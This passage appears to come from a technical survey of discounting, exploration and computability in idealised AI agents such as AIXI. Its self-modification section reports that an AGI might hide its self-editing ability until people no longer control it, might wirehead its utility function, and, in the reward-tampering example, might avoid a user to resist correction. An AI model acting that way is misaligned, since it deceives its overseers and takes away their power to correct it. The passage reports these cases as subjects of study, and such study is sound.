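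### Reasons to leave the program alone

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AGI might not make the edit, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked such changes. It may dislike changing itself, or be unable to remove the conflict without giving up another goal. It may be able to bind its later self in another way. It may want to hide its ability to edit itself until people no longer control it. Finally, the edit may take too long if every nanosecond of delay puts some resources in an expanding universe permanently out of reach.

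Their last reason comes from relativity. The new weights depend on how much time has passed since the edit, but clocks moving at different speeds measure different amounts of time. If the AGI sent a copy of itself on a very fast journey, the copy would return having aged less than the original and might prefer different trade-offs.

The AGI could bind its later self without changing that self's preferences by reducing its intelligence, resources or information. The weakened self would know that its predecessor had been better able to decide, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a serious mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this fails if the later self could face more situations than its predecessor could give instructions for. Editing the weights avoids this problem, because the later self keeps its abilities and can work out what its predecessor would have wanted.

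An agent can postpone the edit for ever when making it causes even a modest loss of reward. For example, suppose the quasi-hyperbolic agent from the previous section, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, can rest for a reward of 0.4 or work to add 0.6 to the next reward. Resting now and editing its later selves so that they always work is worth 2.83 to the agent, compared with 2.2 for resting in every cycle. If making the edit reduces the reward in that cycle by 0.2, editing now is worth 2.63, but leaving the edit to the next self is worth 2.68. An agent that expects its later selves to rest unless edited, but trusts the next self to make the edit, will postpone it in every cycle and end up with 2.2.

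### Why Hibbard's agent doesn't change its discounting

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves what looks like the opposite result, that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting. In his model, a policy π chooses both an action a′ and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. Its value after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, h a′),

where u(h) is the utility of the history and the last term averages over the observations that might follow the action. The agent's policy, π*, always chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard assumes that γ is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

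The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent could do strictly better by switching to some other policy π′. Then π′ would have a higher value than π* after at least one possible observation. But π* also chooses the best available action and next policy at that point, so no policy can have a higher value.

This last step works only if both selves rank policies the same way. A constant γ guarantees this, because the earlier self values everything after the observation at γ times the value the later self assigns it. Hibbard initially allows any weights that depend on the delay and have a finite sum, but in the section on self-modification he replaces them with a constant γ to keep the recursion simple.

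Without this assumption, the proof fails. In the example with rewards of 4, 3 and 1, the second self's best choice gives the first self only 5, while a patient successor would give it 9. The second self is maximising, as the proof requires, but with different weights, so the first self does strictly better by replacing it and no contradiction arises.

Hibbard's assumption is also stronger than necessary. With power discounting, the factor between one cycle and the next changes with the date, but all selves use the same list of weights. The earlier self's value is therefore a positive multiple of the later one's, and the proof still works. Hibbard thus differs from Miller and Yampolskiy in whether the discounting is time-consistent.

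Whether its discounting is geometric or hyperbolic, an agent that judges changes by its present preferences wants its later selves to share them. A geometric agent achieves this by leaving its program alone, but a hyperbolic agent has to edit its program because the old one would rank future rewards differently as time passed.

Even a consistent agent may have a reason to edit itself if others can read its program, a possibility that Hibbard's second assumption rules out. For example, an agent that visibly dislikes giving in to blackmail is a less attractive target. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AGI might change its utility function to cooperate and bargain better.

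### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that how an agent evaluates the future determines what it does when it can edit itself. They distinguish three types of agent.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Response to self-modification |
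|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | its present one | makes itself easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present one | the one it will have then | makes only harmless changes |

(Giving the hedonistic agent correct expectations about its later policy would not change its response.)

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will then be perfectly satisfied whatever happens. With γ = 0.9, it expects a total discounted utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the highest possible value. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy that utility.

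The realistic agent doesn't make the change, because its later self would stop trying to win and its current utility function assigns value to winning. The ignorant agent sees no difference, because it expects to go on playing as planned whatever it does to its program. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the first utility function, at least on the path the agent actually takes. Their theorem covers all optimal policies, whereas Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged.

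All three agents use the same γ throughout their lives, and their edits can change the policy or the utility function but not γ. The theorems therefore do not cover inconsistent discounting, but the distinction between the agents is still useful. An ignorant agent is naive in the sense of the previous section. In the example with rewards of 4, 3 and 1, it expects a value of 9 with or without the edit, so it would not give up any reward to make it. A realistic agent is foresighted and would give up some reward. It can keep its later behaviour optimal by its present standards without changing anything if γ is constant, but it has to make an edit if its weights are inconsistent.

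Ignoring the conflict can be an advantage when people want to correct an agent's goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent whose reward function wrongly favours rocks. If the agent meets the user, the user changes the function to favour diamonds. An agent that takes this change into account avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while one that ignores it meets the user and then gathers diamonds as intended. Making an agent foresighted enough to repair its discounting may therefore also give it a reason to resist correction.

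### Could the agent make the edit, and would it last?

AIXI, as Hutter defined it, would not rewrite itself, because it plans naively and doesn't account for the conflict between its current and future preferences. Its program is also outside the environment, so its actions can't change the program.

An agent that runs on a physical computer could in principle discover the conflict and a way to edit its program. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent can make any change at any time and knows what each change will do. They leave agents that must learn these effects to later work. Whether a learning agent takes such changes into account may depend on its algorithm. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally do so, while Q-learning, which updates as if the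 agent will take the best next action, may naturally ignore them.

An agent's ability to edit itself can also be more dangerous than the flaw it repairs. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents with four kinds of imperfection. Misalignment does not grow over time in an agent whose only flaw is the wrong discount factor, but it can grow exponentially in one that sometimes fails to choose the best action, because that agent may also choose bad edits.

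A later self might also be able to undo the edit, but it has no reason to if the edit replaced all the weights the agent uses to judge its actions, including further edits. In the example with rewards of 4, 3 and 1, the edited second self values patience at 7, and restoring its old weights would lead it to take the branch it now values at 3. The agent's owner could still restore the old program.

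The edit is less secure if it changes the agent's instructions but not its weights. Suppose an agent with a receding horizon of 1,000 cycles is in the stopping environment and adds a command to stop in cycle 1000. When that cycle arrives, the agent still has its old weights and would rather wait until cycle 1999, so it deletes the command if there is no penalty for doing so. But waiting would raise the reward only from 0.9990 to 0.9995, so a penalty of 0.001 for deleting the command would be enough to make the agent stop.

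## How does the horizon affect what the agent can learn?

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to give up some reward to try actions whose results it can't predict. What it learns increases its reward only later, so a short-sighted agent explores too little. A longer horizon makes exploring more worthwhile, but each period of exploration also has to last longer. If the horizon grows as fast as the agent's age, exploration can take up a fixed share of its time.

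### Giving up on the better arm

In a two-armed bandit, the agent chooses between two arms in every cycle, and its choices don't affect the rewards the arms give later. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.55, while arm B gives either 1 or 0. The agent knows that B's probability of giving 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2 and considers both equally likely. B's expected reward is therefore 0.5 at the start, so an agent that counts only the current reward never tries B.

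Each reward from B multiplies the odds that B is the good kind by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. Pulling arm A gives the agent no information about B, and with geometric discounting the agent weighs future rewards the same way at every age. So once the agent switches to A, it never switches back.

Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent considers pulling B until failures outnumber payments by one, then pulling A for ever. Compared with pulling A from the start, this plan gains 1.97 in discounted reward if B is good and loses 0.52 if B is bad, so it is worthwhile if the odds that B is good are above 0.27. These odds are 1 at the start and 0.25 after a single failure, so the agent tries B but gives up as soon as failures outnumber payments. If B is good, the agent gives up on it with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

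| γ | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up on B | Chance of giving up on a good B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never tries B | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

All four agents are Bayes-optimal, meaning that they maximise expected discounted reward under their prior. The classical method for finding the Bayes-optimal choice in bandits, which Leike credits to Gittins (1979), calculates one number for each arm independently of the others. But an agent that follows the best policy for a given γ may not find the better arm.

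With power discounting, the minimum odds of B being good that justify another test fall towards zero as the agent ages. The agent therefore always returns to B eventually and, if B is good, finds out.

### Growing horizons where no mistake is permanent

Hutter proved a similar result for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In an ergodic process, the agent eventually gets from any state to any other, whatever it does. If a Bayes-optimal agent has a prior that covers only these environments and an effective horizon that grows without limit, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value.

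The proof, as Leike presents it, compares the agent with a policy that forgets everything it has learned, explores from scratch and then acts on what it finds. For any desired accuracy, the exploration takes a fixed number of cycles. If it takes 1,000 and the weights are 1/(k(k+1)), those cycles have half the remaining weight when exploration starts at cycle 1,000 but only 1% when it starts at cycle 100,000, so an agent that started again that late would lose almost no value. With γ = 0.99, they have 99.996% of the remaining weight whenever exploration starts.

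The Bayes-optimal agent maximises its average value over the environments in its prior, so its average shortfall from the optimum is no larger than the forgetful policy's, which tends to zero. Since the true environment keeps a positive share of the agent's belief, the agent's shortfall there must also tend to zero.

Leike warns that people have often misread the general theorem behind this proof. The theorem requires the comparison policy to do well from the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, not the histories that the comparison policy would have produced. The forgetful policy meets this requirement because it ignores the past.

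The result doesn't cover AIXI, whose prior also contains environments with permanent traps. A bad prior like the one described earlier, which makes AIXI expect that switching arms will end all rewards, can keep it on one arm of a bandit forever, as long as that arm gives some reward. A very short horizon can help. Leike points out that AIXI with a horizon of one cycle succeeds at sequence prediction, because it ignores any threat to its later rewards.

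### Two standards for learning

To say what it means to learn in every computable environment, let D_t be the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy π in cycle t:

D_t = V*_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h),

where h is the agent's own history so far and both values are divided by Γ_t, so that late cycles count as much as early ones. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if D_t tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment μ of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average (D_1 + … + D_n)/n does. The weak standard lets the agent make serious mistakes for ever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its life.

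Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments. The proof starts with an environment where the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. If an agent chooses "down" throughout a block of cycles with just over a quarter of the remaining weight (three cycles are enough when γ = 0.9), its value at the start of the block is at most 3/8, compared with 1/2 for always choosing "up". A strongly optimal agent therefore never does this after some cycle T.

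We can now change the environment so that after cycle T, a full block of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never completes a block, so it never notices the change and still earns at most 1/2. Always choosing "down" would be worth at least 3/4, so the gap never falls below 1/4. The argument holds even if the agent's policy is incomputable, because the new environment only needs to contain T and the block length.

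Leike concludes from such examples that an agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon, to be asymptotically optimal.

### Tests that take up half a lifetime

The weak standard allows the agent to keep exploring, but not too much. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy can meet even this standard. Lattimore and Hutter let "up" give a reward of 1/2 and "down" a reward of 1/4. If the agent chose "down" from cycle t to cycle 2t for infinitely many t, its average gap would be at least 1/64 infinitely often. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop choosing "down" for such long stretches after some cycle T.

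They then change the environment so that only such a stretch, started after cycle T, unlocks a reward of 1. The agent never unlocks it, and its gap is at least 1/8 in every later cycle. The agent's horizon is as long as its age, so a test that starts in cycle 1,000 has to run until cycle 2,000. The agent must either spend a fixed share of its life on tests or miss rewards within its horizon.

With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. It works as follows:

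1. List all the deterministic computable environments. In each cycle, find the first one that agrees with the history and take the best action for it.
2. In cycle t, start a burst of exploration with probability 1/t.
3. During a burst, which lasts about log t cycles, choose each action by tossing a coin.

The policy eventually settles on one environment from the list, because the true environment is on it and is always consistent with the history. Suppose this environment leads to serious mistakes in more than a vanishing share of cycles. Infinitely many bursts then start in such cycles. Because the horizon is constant, the bursts eventually become longer than it, and the coin tosses in each one then have the same positive chance of producing the best actions for the true environment over the whole horizon. With infinitely many attempts, this is certain to happen eventually. The agent then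 sees something that its chosen environment ruled out, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

The bursts also take up very little time. With natural logarithms, the agent explores in only about 100 of the first million cycles. (The coin tosses make the policy random, but Lattimore and Hutter explain how to replace them with a fixed sequence.)

They expected the positive result to extend to horizons that grow like log t and the negative one to horizons proportional to t, which left a wide range between them. Lattimore later narrowed this range. Leike reports Lattimore's theorem that a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, meaning that H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε. If the horizon meets this condition and never shrinks, an agent called BayesExp is weakly optimal.

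BayesExp calculates how much it expects it could learn over its effective horizon. If this is more than a threshold ε_t, it spends the whole horizon learning as much as possible. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the number of learning phases by cycle t is at most roughly proportional to 1/ε_t. Each phase lasts H_t(ε_t) cycles, so their total length becomes negligible compared with t if H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t, which is the theorem's condition. When the horizon grows more slowly than t, some threshold that falls slowly enough meets this condition.

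### Why AIXI stops exploring

BayesExp adds exploration that doesn't maximise expected reward. Orseau (2013) proved in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* that AIXI, which has no such addition, can fail to learn. The theorem refutes Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, and it applies to every Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments.

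In Leike's version of the proof, action β always gives a reward of 1/2. Action α leads into a corridor without rewards. If the agent enters in cycle t, the corridor is so long that at most 1/t of the weight remaining at entry is left when the agent comes out.

Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its value on entering would be at most 1/t, and it would know this, because a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy. But the agent gives the true environment some positive weight w, which never falls below its initial value because nothing the agent sees contradicts that environment. Always choosing β therefore has an expected value of at least w/2. Once 1/t is much smaller than w/2, entering the corridor is no longer the best choice, so the agent stops entering it.

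Suppose that after the agent has stopped, the environment changes so that α leads to a reward of 1 for ever. The agent keeps choosing β and earning 1/2, so its gap is 1/2 in every later cycle. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

The corridor has to be as long as the agent's horizon, so the environment is computable only if the horizon is. The proof therefore doesn't cover the universal discount, because no program can compute its horizon. For computable discount functions, a longer horizon doesn't help, because the corridor grows with it. Hutter's theorem about ergodic processes is still true, because a process with a fixed, finite number of states can't contain ever longer corridors.

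Orseau argues that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational. Given its prior, AIXI expects to lose more than it gains by exploring, and the agents that learn must explore even when they expect a loss. Which agent does better depends on whether there really is a hidden reward behind α.

### Predictions over the whole horizon

An agent that explores at random can achieve strong asymptotic optimality, at least if its horizon is bounded. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove this for an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. The proof that deterministic policies cannot meet this standard relied on a cycle T after which the agent never completes another test. A random policy can keep testing for ever, even as the probability of a test falls to zero.

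In each cycle, Inq considers expeditions of every length m, each designed to teach it as much as possible in m steps. It takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from that expedition, but at most 1/(m²(m + 1)). Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, because getting stuck in long ones would make its value collapse infinitely often. To complete a ten-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition ten times, with a probability of at most 1/1,100 each time, so the chance is below one in 10^30. The guarantee about the limit therefore gives little idea of how soon the agent will learn.

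As Inq learns, its forecasts for any fixed number of cycles ahead converge to the truth. This is enough for a bounded horizon but not for a growing one. Suppose a forecast made in cycle t for k cycles ahead has an error of k/(k + t). For 100 cycles ahead, the error falls to about 0.0001 by cycle 1,000,000. But if the agent always looks as far ahead as its age, k = t and the error stays at 1/2. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected, but did not prove, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

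Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's forecasts of what will happen under its own policy converge over the entire future, so it learns the value of that policy whatever its horizon. This answers part of Hutter's worry in 2000 that an agent with a long horizon must rely on forecasts too far ahead to be reliable. The difficulty is learning what would happen under policies the agent doesn't follow, which it also needs to know to choose well.

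### Thompson sampling

Leike studies another random agent, which uses Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon H_t(ε_t), and then draws again. Here ε_t is the share of the remaining discount weight that lies beyond the horizon. This share falls to zero, so the agent eventually follows each policy for long enough to cover almost all of the remaining weight. If it draws an environment with a reward at the end of a long corridor, it goes far enough to find out whether the reward is there.

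Leike proves that a Thompson agent's expected gap E[D_t] tends to zero in every environment of any countable class, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. This doesn't contradict the negative result for power discounting, which is about deterministic policies and the average gap over a single life. A Thompson agent may still sometimes spend half its life on a test, as long as this becomes less and less likely. Leike leaves open whether the average gap also tends to zero.

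In one of Leike's examples with geometric discounting, the agent keeps taking two steps towards a reward that isn't there. It would do better to turn back after the first step, but it has committed itself to the second. With γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 101 arms. One gives a reward of 0.99, another gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent knows which arm gives 0.99, but not which of the other 100 gives 1. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always takes the 0.99 and loses a total of 1 over 100 cycles compared with always pulling the best arm. A Thompson agent tries about 50 worthless arms before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 even if it pulls each of them only once.

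Cohen and colleagues compared approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids with one hidden source of reward. All three planned only six steps ahead, with γ = 0.99. They did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the others on a 20 × 20 grid, probably because it often drew an environment in which the reward was more than six steps away. All its actions then had the same estimated value, so it moved at random.

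### From learning to total reward

The gap D_t uses the agent's own discount weights, so an agent can close it and still collect little total reward. Leike therefore also considers regret, the highest expected sum of the first m rewards that any policy could achieve minus the expected sum that the agent achieves. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per cycle, regret divided by m, tends to zero.

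He proves that an agent whose expected gap tends to zero has sublinear regret if the environment lets it recover from mistakes and its discount function meets three conditions:

- Every weight γ_t is positive. Otherwise the agent could do anything in the cycles without weight.
- The weights never increase. If they rose and fell, the agent might accept large losses in the cycles with low weight.
- H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε. Otherwise the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its life exploring.

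An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows any policy up to cycle t and then switches to the best one ends up with almost the same value as if it had followed the best policy from the start, with the difference vanishing as t grows. Whether an environment is recoverable can depend on the discount function. Suppose a mistake always leads to ten cycles without reward in an environment that otherwise gives a reward of 1 per cycle. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.95, those ten cycles have 40% of the remaining weight whenever the mistake happens. With subgeometric weights e^(−√t)/√t, they have about 5% in cycle 10,000 and 0.5% in cycle 1,000,000.

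The theorem is therefore most useful for horizons that grow without limit but more slowly than the agent's age.

| Discounting | Effective horizon | Can a deterministic policy be weakly optimal in all computable environments? | Does a fixed delay matter less with age? | Does it meet the three conditions for sublinear regret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | constant | yes | no | yes |
| Subgeometric | grows like √k | yes | yes | yes |
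| Power | proportional to k | no | yes | no |
| Near-harmonic | grows like k² | no | yes | no |

The impossibility result counts against the quadratic discounting that Hutter recommended, though less than it may seem. It concerns the hardest computable environments, and in ergodic processes the same growing horizon helps the agent learn.

If the environment doesn't allow recovery, even AIμ can have linear regret, because it maximizes discounted reward rather than total reward. With γ = 0.5, for example, it prefers a single reward of 1 in cycle 1 to a reward of 0.9 in every later cycle, and its regret then grows by 0.9 per cycle.

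Low regret also doesn't imply that the gap closes. If an agent in a two-armed bandit pulls a worthless arm only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it does so 20 times in the first million cycles, so its regret is low. But with geometric discounting, its gap is at least 1 − γ each time it pulls that arm.

### Heaven and hell

In some environments, the agent can never recover from a wrong first action. In an example Leike takes from Hutter, one action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 in every cycle, and the other leads to "hell", where it is 0 in every cycle. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot find out which environment it is in before it acts. Whichever action it chooses, its regret after m cycles is m in one of the two environments. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both.

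A different horizon can't help, because there is nothing to learn before the choice and no way to use what the agent learns afterwards. Asymptotic optimality doesn't rule out this failure. Every action in hell has a value of 0, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is also 0, and the agent counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a strongly optimal agent as one that eventually performs optimally "from its position", however bad that position is.

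Meeting the standard can even lead an agent into a trap. Suppose a third action gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves the other two available. An agent that considers both environments equally likely expects 0.5 per cycle from either gamble, so it always chooses the third action, whatever its discount function. But one of the gambles would always take it to heaven, so its gap is 0.4 in every cycle. To be asymptotically optimal in both environments, the agent would eventually have to gamble, and in at least one of them it would have at least a 1/2 probability of ending up in hell. Leike credits Toby Ord with the general form of this dilemma, which is that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

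## Can an agent with an infinite horizon be computed or approximated?

No program can compute AIXI's actions for every history, whether the horizon is finite or infinite. But if the discount weights have a finite sum and the agent accepts a small loss, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on a good action. An infinite horizon makes this harder under only one of two definitions of value, the one that excludes all rewards from futures that end.

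### Guesses that eventually settle

A function f is limit computable if some program prints a series of guesses for each input x, and these guesses converge to f(x). The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is an example. We can run the program and guess "no" until it stops, then change the guess to "yes". The guess changes at most once, so it always ends up right, but we never know whether a "no" is final.

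The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they are from being solvable by ordinary programs. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | A program finds the answer and stops. | Is this number prime? |
| Σ1 | A program can confirm a "yes" but may run for ever if the answer is "no". | Does this program halt? |
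| Δ2 | A program's guesses settle on the answer. A program with a halting oracle finds it and stops. | Which of two programs halts first, if either does? |
| Π2 | A program with a halting oracle can confirm a "no" but may run for ever if the answer is "yes". | Does this program halt on every input? |
| Δ3 | The guesses of a program with a halting oracle settle on the answer. | |
| Δ4 | The same, with an oracle one level stronger. | |

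Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, used the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how incomputable AIXI is. They argue that a model of a perfect agent should be limit computable (Δ2), because an ordinary computer cannot approximate a model above that level, which would make the model useless as a guide to practical research.

### What the mixture costs

AIXI's mixture ξ adds up the weights of all programs that agree with the history. As we run more programs for longer, we find more that agree, so our estimate of ξ only rises. But to predict the next percept, AIXI divides one such estimate by another, and the ratio can rise or fall. AIXI's predictions are therefore limit computable but not computable.

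Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI itself is not computable, whichever universal machine it uses. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. An environment μ could run the same program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acted as predicted, and give 1 in every cycle after its first deviation. AIXI would never deviate, so it would always receive 0 and learn to expect 0. But it would also keep giving μ some positive weight w, so deviating would have an expected value of at least w. Once AIXI expected less than w from its usual policy, it would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

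A finite lifetime doesn't avoid this result. For any single lifetime m, only finitely many histories matter, so some program prints a finite table of the right actions, but nobody knows which table is right. Leike and Hutter therefore ask whether one program can produce the right policy for every m, and they prove that none can.

### Two definitions of value

AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop printing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. A policy's value depends on how we count the rewards received before death.

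Write ν(x_k … x_t) for the probability of the percepts from cycle k to cycle t, given the history and the policy's actions. The iterative value is

W = (1/Γ_k) · lim_(m→∞) Σ_(x_k … x_m) ν(x_k … x_m) · (γ_k r_k + … + γ_m r_m),

and the recursive value is

V = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(t ≥ k) Σ_(x_k … x_t) ν(x_k … x_t) · γ_t r_t.

The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of the percepts up to that reward. The iterative value multiplies each reward by the probability of the percepts up to cycle m, however much later that is, so a reward counts only if the environment continues forever afterwards. Hutter's formula for AIXI with a finite horizon has the iterative form, since it multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of the percepts up to cycle m_k.

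Leike and Hutter compare the two in a small environment. Action α gives a reward of 1 in cycle 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The table leaves out the common factor γ_1/Γ_1.

| Last cycle considered | Iterative value of α | Recursive value of α | Value of β under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
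| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| no last cycle | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The iterative agent chooses β and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had. This can happen even when the environment isn't certain to end. If β gave 0.5 and α gave 1 but had a 60% chance of ending the environment, the iterative value of α would be 0.4, and the agent would still choose β.

In an environment that is certain to continue, both definitions give the same value, so the choice between them makes no difference to AIμ. It does matter to AIXI, which maximises expected reward only under the recursive definition. Leike and Hutter (2017) call the recursive definition arguably the correct one in the journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*.

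Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that we can use the recursive value without treating missing probability as death. A program that stops printing may have stopped making predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next. If the agent then assumes the worst possible continuation, and the lowest possible reward is 0, the result is the recursive value.

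The two readings differ if the lowest reward is above 0. In a version of Wyeth and Hutter's example with the rewards halved, a safe action gives 0.5, and a risky action gives 1 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. Cycle t has weight 2^(−t).

| How the agent counts missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative: only futures that never end count | 0.5 | 0 |
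| Recursive: rewards count until the end | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Ignorance: the lowest reward, 0.5, continues | 0.5 | 0.67 |

An agent that interprets missing probability as death prefers the safe action, while an agent that interprets it as ignorance prefers the risky action, even though it assumes the worst.

### Why an infinite horizon is harder for the iterative agent

Increasing m only adds nonnegative terms to the recursive value. A program can therefore increase m and the running time together. Its estimate of the weighted sum, before division by the probability of the history, then rises towards the correct sum, so the infinite horizon adds no further difficulty.

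The iterative value can also fall as m grows. Suppose a program in the mixture gives a reward of 1 in cycle 1, prints percepts for a billion cycles and then stops. Once it stops, its first reward no longer counts. Knowing the iterative value would therefore require knowing which programs print forever, which is a Π2 question. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces the influence of late rewards, and here a late event cancels an early reward with a large weight.

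Negative rewards could also make the recursive sum fall, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that the value then generally can't be approximated from below. Limit computability should still hold if the weights have a finite sum, because rewards beyond some distant cycle matter very little, but Leike and Hutter's proof assumes that no reward is negative.

### Ties between actions

A program that can approximate the value of each action may still fail to settle on the best one. If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the estimates eventually show which is better. But if both values are exactly 0.5, the order of the estimates may keep switching, and the program may keep changing its choice forever. A fixed rule for ties, such as "prefer α", helps only if the program can distinguish a tie from a very small difference. Detecting ties raises Leike and Hutter's bound for the exact agent by one level.

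Ties between actions can make an optimal agent hard to compute, as the following environment shows. The agent observes a number n, and the environment draws an input i at random without revealing it. Action β then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Action α gives the same reward if program n halts on input i, and nothing otherwise. The actions tie exactly when program n halts on every input, so the choice made by an optimal agent that prefers α in ties would reveal whether it does, which is a Π2 question. However, the difficulty here depends on the tie rule, because an agent that always chose β would also be optimal.

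The abstract of both versions of the paper states that AIXI is not limit computable. The theorems prove this for the iterative agent with an infinite horizon, on at least one universal machine. They place the exact recursive AIXI agent in Δ3 but do not rule out that it is in Δ2.

### Accepting a small loss

The agent can avoid the problem of ties by accepting any action whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the best. For example, a program could keep its current guess until another action's estimated value exceeds that of the guess by more than half the tolerance. As the estimates converge, the guess can change only finitely many times, and the final guess is within the tolerance. (Leike and Hutter's proof rounds the values to a grid instead.) With the recursive value, this approach gives a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon.

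However, the losses can add up, which the proof doesn't account for. In the stopping environment with γ = 0.9, waiting one more cycle always reduces normalised value by less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 in every cycle could therefore wait for ever and lose nearly 0.1, the whole value of stopping late. A tolerance that shrinks over time solves this. If the agent accepts a loss of at most ε/2^t in cycle t, its total loss is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, it has to stop by cycle 3, because waiting would then lose 0.003, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.00125. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance may shrink at any computable rate without changing their result.

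Still, nobody could run the resulting agent, because it has to act at some point and cannot tell whether its current guess is final. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which even an agent with a tolerance of 1/9 would solve the halting problem. After the agent observes a number n, action α gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Action β gives 1 in every cycle if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. This environment has so much weight in the mixture that the two actions always differ in value by at least 1/8, so the agent's choice reveals whether the program halts. On such a machine, no program can calculate how long the guesses take to settle, because otherwise the agent could wait that long and would be computable.

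### How much of the difficulty comes from the horizon

The levels below are upper bounds from Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper. The AIμ rows apply when the discount function is computable and the environment is certain to continue.

| Agent | Finite lifetime, exact | Infinite horizon, exact | Finite lifetime, small loss allowed | Infinite horizon, small loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIμ | Δ2 | Δ2 | Δ1 | Δ1 |
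| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3 | Δ3 | Δ2 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ3 | Δ4 | Δ2 | Δ3 |

Replacing the known environment with the mixture raises the bound by one level, and requiring an exactly optimal action raises it by another. An infinite horizon raises the bound only for the iterative agent, because that agent's value depends on which programs never stop.

AIμ can handle an infinite horizon by cutting off its search where the remaining discount weight is small. With γ = 0.95, ignoring everything beyond the next 104 cycles changes the value of an action by at most 0.005. This makes the nearly optimal agent computable but far from practical, because with two actions and two possible percepts per cycle, there are more than 10^62 possible histories over those 104 cycles.

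AIXI can therefore work with an infinite horizon, although people sometimes say it needs a finite one. If the discount weights have a finite sum, an optimal policy exists, and with the recursive value, a nearly optimal policy is no harder to approximate than with a finite lifetime. A finite horizon would not make AIXI feasible, because the mixture is incomputable either way.

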